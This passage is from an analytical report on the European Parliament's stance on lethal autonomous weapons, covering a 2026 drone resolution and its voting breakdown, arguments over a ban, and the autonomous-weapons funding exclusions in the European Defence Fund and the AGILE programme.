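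Parliament recommended that armies have drone strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles". This seems to mean that soldiers could act without waiting for headquarters, not that the drones would make the decisions, since the preceding paragraph praised Ukraine's decentralised drone units with platoon-level control.

Parliament did expect fully autonomous drones, "once deployed", to bring a risk of autonomous swarms, deep strikes and targeted assassinations. It asked for common rules of engagement for offensive drones and a framework for responsible use covering civilian harm and accountability. It also stressed the importance of drones guided by fibre-optic cable, so the resolution would allow a remedy for jamming that keeps the operator in control.

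It did not call for a ban, define LAWS or explain what makes human control meaningful. It mentioned LAWS only in its opening list of documents, which cited UN recommendations on them but not Parliament's resolutions of 2018 and 2021. These omissions do not withdraw the earlier calls for a ban, but Parliament had put such calls into longer texts on other subjects before and could have done so here.

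HowTheyVote.eu shows only the final vote, so it is unclear whether members proposed an amendment on autonomous weapons that was defeated. A defeated amendment would be much stronger evidence of resistance to a ban than an omission.

Parliament's summary of the resolution leaves out paragraph 180, on human control, and the European Commission did not respond to it in its written follow-up. The Commission had some excuse, because the paragraph is a request to national governments. It had less excuse for not responding to a request for binding EU rules on military drone operations, with ethical safeguards, because Parliament had addressed that request to the Commission.

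### How the groups voted on drones

HowTheyVote.eu gives this breakdown of the vote on 22 January 2026.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 102 | 1 | 8 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 37 | 15 | 24 |
| ECR | 62 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew | 63 | 0 | 1 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 1 | 13 |
| The Left | 2 | 34 | 3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 5 | 2 | 19 |
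| Non-attached | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 483 | 68 | 76 |

Pozņaks said that virtually all groups had supported the report, but most voting members were in favour in only five of the eight. He also said that it had close to 90% support. The 483 votes in favour were 88% of those cast for or against, but 77% when abstentions are included.

Of the 49 Greens who voted on the resolution, 35 supported it and only one voted against, although some press accounts wrongly reported that the Greens opposed it. The opposition on the left came from The Left group, where 34 of 39 voted against.

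A vote for drones is poor evidence that a member opposes a ban. A Green who wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons could still support the resolution to help Ukraine, or because of paragraph 180. The Left's votes are equally poor evidence of its members' views on a ban, since those who opposed rearmament had many other paragraphs to object to. The change in ECR is slightly more informative. Nearly the whole group abstained on the call for a ban in 2018, while 62 of its 65 voting members supported a text with a human-in-the-loop principle in 2026. This suggests that ECR can accept human control as a principle, though few members probably based their vote on one paragraph in 327.

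### The reply to the argument from competition

Supporters of a ban see competition as the reason to have one. Bütikofer and colleagues wrote in their 2018 motion that LAWS could drastically speed up hostile military interaction, and they cited the company founders' warning about wars on timescales faster than people can comprehend. If each side builds the weapons for fear that the other will, both end up with them and neither gains an advantage, so the fear of falling behind is a reason to negotiate early. This reply is sound if the other powers join a ban, but it doesn't address what Europe should do if they refuse.

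A treaty would at least address the complaint about self-imposed limits. According to *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that function without human control or oversight and that armies cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, and it would regulate other autonomous weapons. That could allow missile defence and much else that the EPP wanted to protect. But it would still be difficult to check what software a drone is running.

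In the 2018 debate, Fabio Massimo Castaldo asked whether the "presumed advantages" of autonomous weapons would really exceed the risks, which he said included errors, hacking and unforeseen situations. Parliament included some of these risks in the adopted text, which mentions badly written code and cyber-attacks. His point about errors is stronger than the one about hacking, because a single fault could affect every drone with the same software. The hacking risk is less clear, since a drone that works without a radio link gives an attacker one fewer way in.

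The Greens and the EPP members agreed that Europe could influence the rules. The Greens expected joint action to strengthen the EU's position in the world, and the EPP members thought an EU definition could help shape international standards. They differed over what Europe should do until other powers accepted those standards. The Greens wanted to stop work on the weapons immediately, while the EPP members feared giving up too much before anyone else did.

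## The evidence each side uses and the funding rules

Two of the disagreements between supporters of a ban and sceptics are partly about facts and law. One is over whether the military value of autonomy outweighs the risk of error, and the other is over whether limits should be legally binding. Most of the recent evidence on error concerns software that helps people choose targets, not weapons that select targets on their own. The two binding rules Parliament has helped to write both govern funding.

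### Military need and the risk of error

SEDE and Parliament's human rights subcommittee held a joint workshop on human control over military AI in July 2026. Experts told members that US targeting capacity had risen and that some algorithms had lost accuracy in Ukraine. Someone sceptical of a ban would stress the increased capacity, while a supporter would stress the loss of accuracy.

Targeting capacity is roughly how many targets a force can find, check and attack in a given time. It matters because many targets move. A rocket launcher can fire and drive off within minutes, so an army that needs an hour to identify it will probably lose it. A government that gave up a large increase in capacity would put its own soldiers at risk, which is what the EPP members feared in 2018.

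But a rise in capacity doesn't show that an army has to take people out of the decision. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* describes Project Maven as the most visible American system. Maven helps frontline operators identify and strike targets, which the chain of command has to approve. If the increase came from systems like this, the US achieved it with people still approving attacks, which would suggest that armies could keep much of the benefit of military AI under a ban on LAWS. A sceptic could fairly answer that Maven wouldn't help a drone that has lost its radio link, or a ship with five seconds to stop a missile.

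Approval can also become a formality. An officer who checks 480 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each. According to investigative reporting that cep cites, the Israeli system Habsora recommended sites in Gaza to bomb, including the homes of junior operatives, at a volume that no human analysts could match. Most people wouldn't call Habsora an autonomous weapon, because it did not attack the targets itself. Yet human control is hard to call meaningful if an officer approves each recommendation within seconds. A ban that applied only to weapons with no human in the loop would not address this problem.

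The loss of accuracy in Ukraine is more directly relevant to autonomous weapons, because a drone that picks its own targets may use the same kind of recognition software. Such software tends to do worse when the battlefield stops resembling the images it learned from, for example because the enemy has changed its camouflage or snow has fallen. Higher capacity then makes the damage worse. Suppose that software proposes 100 targets a day and gets 90 of them right. If the volume rises tenfold and accuracy falls to 70%, the number of wrong targets goes from 10 a day to 300. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

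Someone who checks the targets could catch some of those mistakes, but a fully autonomous weapon operates without that check. This is a good argument for human control, at least if the person has time to look. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because engineers can retrain an algorithm that has lost accuracy. The argument also lacks a comparison with soldiers, who misidentify targets too, especially when they are tired or under fire. A sceptic could accept every finding about Ukraine and still think that the software does better. To settle this, researchers would need error rates for autonomous weapons and for soldiers in similar conditions, which evidence about some algorithms in one war can't provide.

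Netta Goussac, a specialist in the law of weapons, set out conditions for human control at the workshop. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which she had earlier written with colleagues at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes three ways to keep control. An army can limit the weapon itself, by restricting its types of target and where and for how long it operates. It can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. It can also make sure that a person is able to supervise the weapon and step in.

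Control in this sense is a matter of degree. A commander who sends a drone over one valley for an hour has limited where and when it can attack. If the valley is empty of civilians, it matters less that nobody approves each strike on a tank. The same drone over a town would need much closer supervision. This view of control fits regulation more easily than a flat ban, though a treaty could still prohibit weapons that nobody can limit or supervise.

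On 28 September 2026 Parliament's Directorate-General for External Policies published a study of military AI and human rights. The study found that the growing use of AI in military systems creates challenges for human control, accountability and the protection of human rights, and it proposed stronger oversight at EU level, according to Πιτσιλλούδης's report for the Cyprus News Agency, *Κινδύνους για τα ανθρώπινα δικαιώματα από τη χρήση ΤΝ σε στρατιωτικά συστήματα* (2026). Castaldo and Nicolai raised similar concerns in 2018. But the study covers military AI in general and proposes oversight rather than prohibition, so supporters of a ban can cite its findings more easily than its recommendations. The study also came too late to influence AGILE, because negotiators had settled the wording in July.

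### The European Defence Fund

Within months of the 2018 resolution, the Greens had a chance to write their demand on defence money into binding law through the European Defence Fund (EDF). Reinhard Bütikofer was the group's shadow rapporteur for the fund.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the fund early on 20 February 2019. In Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, Bütikofer said that during that night's negotiations the group had secured a clause keeping the fund's money from autonomous weapons. This is the group's own account, but it is plausible, since the Greens had asked for such a rule in writing five months earlier. They can't have done it alone, though, since the "right-wing majority" that Bütikofer said had made the deal with the Council must have accepted the clause.

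The Greens disliked almost everything else about the fund. Bütikofer called the result a scandal and objected that Parliament would have no say in how the Commission spent the money and that arms exports would increase. The group complained that the fund could pay for weapons of mass destruction, white phosphorus and depleted uranium ammunition. After Parliament approved the deal in April, Bütikofer described the exclusion as "the only glimmer of hope" in Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019). He said the group would keep fighting for a worldwide ban, so he evidently did not see the funding rule as a substitute.

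The regulation that established the fund followed on 29 April 2021. It bars support for developing anything that international law prohibits and, separately, lethal autonomous weapons that can carry out "strikes against humans" without "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the attack. The fund may still support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

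Each part of that sentence narrows the exclusion, and the word "possibility" probably narrows it most. The drone that attacks a tank after losing its radio link normally waits for an operator to confirm the target, so human control is possible, at least when the link works. A company could therefore argue that the drone is eligible even though it sometimes attacks without approval. Parliament's 2018 definition would probably have covered the drone.

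The phrase "strikes against humans" leaves room for weapons that attack radars, empty vehicles or other drones. A tank is harder to classify because it has a crew. The phrase could cover any attack likely to kill people, or only attacks that target people as such. The first reading would make the exclusion much stronger.

The regulation's exception for defensive countermeasures is similar to one the EPP proposed in its 2018 motion, but it omits the EPP's condition that people should decide on attacks against crewed aircraft. The regulation also doesn't define "meaningful" or "defensive".

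### How the exclusion entered AGILE

The Commission proposed AGILE on 25 March 2026 without an exclusion for autonomous weapons. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excluded only projects that already had full funding and products that international law prohibits. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered one disproportionate for a short pilot programme, and it entered "N/A" under fundamental rights.

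The omission mattered because some money would have moved from the EDF, which excluded autonomous weapons, to AGILE, which did not. The Commission planned to take AGILE's €115 million from the EDF, another defence industry programme and the EU space programme.

| Text | Date in 2026 | Rule on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 25 March | None |
| Council mandate | 3 June | No money for systems outside a responsible human chain of command and control, or that armies cannot use in accordance with humanitarian law |
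| Committee report by Picula and Ijabs | 25 June | None in Parliament's summary |
| Compromise between Parliament and Council | 15 July, endorsed 22 July | The EDF's exclusion, with the same exception for defence |
| Plenary vote | 6 October | Compromise approved by 536 to 101, with 16 abstentions |

The Council acted first, when national ambassadors approved its negotiating mandate on 3 June. Gessant, in *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*, credits the Council with adding the exclusion and another for cluster munitions. The wording differs from the EDF's and resembles that of CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the UN expert group's draft text, which requires states to ensure accountability by operating LAWS "within a responsible chain of human command and control". National governments negotiate in that group, so they may have reused a phrase they already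 knew.

The Council joined its two conditions with "or", so a weapon would have been ineligible if it met just one of them. *Towards comprehensive regulation* (European Student Think Tank, 2025) quotes António Guterres's call for a treaty, which joined similar conditions with "and".

The committees adopted their position three weeks later. Parliament's announcement, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026), emphasised simpler rules for small firms and letting Ukraine buy the resulting products. Members also wanted tighter control over who could acquire the results, according to CDE Almería's *Los eurodiputados respaldan el nuevo programa de innovación en defensa*. The European Parliament's summary of the report by Tonino Picula and Ivars Ijabs describes many amendments on objectives, the work programme and evaluation, but none on autonomous weapons. A summary can easily omit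 a change to one line of an eligibility article, so the committees may still have proposed one.

The July compromise contains an exclusion that uses the EDF's wording rather than that of the Council of the European Union. The text the Council sent to the committee chairs also has a new recital, or explanatory paragraph, on the subject. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) has no such recital. The separate exclusion for cluster munitions stayed in.

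The Council was probably the first institution to put an exclusion into AGILE, and Gessant is right to that extent, but the Council did not write the final version. Parliament may have insisted on the 2021 wording, or both sides may have preferred a test that companies and officials already knew. Either way, the clause goes back to the February 2019 deal, for which the Greens can reasonably claim credit.

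The change of wording had mixed effects. The Council's version was not limited to strikes against humans, so it could have covered a weapon that attacked only vehicles. But a commander who takes responsibility for a drone's mission arguably meets that version's requirement for a responsible chain of command, even if nobody controls the drone's choice of target. The EDF's wording at least addresses the choice of target and the attack.

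### How the Commission will apply it

Because AGILE is meant to be fast, the Commission may award funding on the basis of an applicant's own declaration that its project is eligible and check the supporting documents afterwards. It must finish the full evaluation within four months of the application deadline and cannot pay until it has. If the project turns out to be ineligible, the Commission ends the agreement. A company could therefore win an award for an excluded weapon, but it shouldn't receive any money for it.

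The new recital adds that the exclusion must not place an undue administrative burden on applicants and that checking it must not delay the programme. These limits are reasonable for a ten-person start-up making a navigation sensor, but less reassuring for a weapon whose autonomy depends on software settings. An evaluator would need to understand the software, and perhaps test it, to know what the weapon could do without an operator.

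The wording of the exclusion may also leave a loophole. AGILE excludes actions "for the development of" these autonomous weapons, but uses the broader phrase "related to" for cluster munitions. The programme pays for development, field tests, demonstrations and help in finding buyers. A company that had built an autonomous weapon with other money could argue that testing it was not development. The Commission could answer that testing and refining a product are part of developing it, which seems to fit the purpose of the rule better.

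The recital is stricter in one respect, because it makes the eligibility of new defence products subject to developments in international law. If states concluded a treaty against some autonomous weapons and it applied in the EU, AGILE could no longer support those weapons, even if the EDF wording allowed it.

Much military AI remains eligible for funding. According to Euronews (2026), AGILE would finance, for example, AI systems for military decision-making and situational awareness. These are similar to the systems that prompted the concerns about rushed approval, and the exclusion does not apply to them as long as a person can control the attack.

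### What the groups said about AGILE

The Greens promoted AGILE as a boost to EU sovereignty and viewed it much more favourably than they had viewed the EDF in 2019, although both programmes had the same exclusion. Russia's war in Ukraine probably explains some of the difference, as does AGILE's smaller budget, which is less than 2% of the EDF's €7.3 billion.

ECR's public statements were about speed and industry. After the committee vote in June (76 to 8, with 7 abstentions), Michał Dworczyk, the group's shadow rapporteur in SEDE, said "the speed of innovation is becoming as important as innovation itself". Elena Donazzan, its shadow rapporteur in the industry committee, said defence innovation must not "remain trapped in slow procedures". Both quotations come from the ECR Group's *ECR welcomes Parliament position on AGILE Programme to speed up defence innovation*, which does not mention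 autonomous weapons.

In Eunews' *Difesa, via libera della Plenaria di Strasburgo al programma AGILE* (2026), Donazzan called the plenary result excellent for European and Italian defence companies, especially smaller ones, and was pleased that Europe finally had a fast and flexible instrument. The law already contained the exclusion by then, so she evidently did not think the exclusion spoiled the programme, but this does not mean she supports a ban. Picula, who led for SEDE, also emphasised the path "from innovation to deployment", according to The Brussels Times.

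### Paying for a weapon and allowing one

A funding rule limits only what the EU pays for. A national defence ministry can still finance a weapon that AGILE would reject, and the country's army can use that weapon as far as national and international law permit.

The rule also applies to projects, not companies. Suppose a start-up uses an AGILE grant to develop a camera that recognises vehicles in poor light. A year later, a defence ministry pays the same firm to put the camera on a drone that attacks without approval. If the firm really had developed the camera for some other use, the EU would have paid for one of the weapon's most important parts without funding an excluded project.

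The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not close this gap. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If the start-up also sold its recognition software to the police or a warehouse operator, the Act would apply to the software because its use would no longer be exclusively military. But an army's use of the software to kill people would not by itself bring it under the Act.

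The exemption reflects the EU's limited powers, since the treaties leave national security to governments. The French institute IRIS notes that the EU has no formal competence in military AI but can influence it indirectly through industrial policy. IRIS's *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024) expresses doubt that even the limits on LAWS will substantially affect development and production, because the concepts they rest on are too ambiguous.

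That argument is broadly persuasive, but it goes a little far. A company that asked for EU money to build a drone that hunts people, with no way for anyone to intervene, should be refused. But few companies would need to ask for that, because letting an operator call off the attack might be enough to make the drone eligible. The exclusion is useful mainly as a precedent and to keep the EU from funding the most extreme designs.

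The funding restriction is the kind of self-imposed limit that the EPP warned about in 2018, but the sceptics lose little from it because governments that think they need the weapons can pay for them nationally. A binding limit on use would have to come from a treaty or national law, and Parliament can adopt neither.

Even the funding limit is temporary, because AGILE runs only for 2027, also the last year of the EDF's current budget. The regulation doesn't settle whether the limit will apply to future defence programmes. The Commission described AGILE as a testbed for parts of its planned European Competitiveness Fund, which would run from 2028 to 2034. Its first draft of AGILE omitted the exclusion, although the EDF already had one, so members who want to keep it have reason to check the next proposal.
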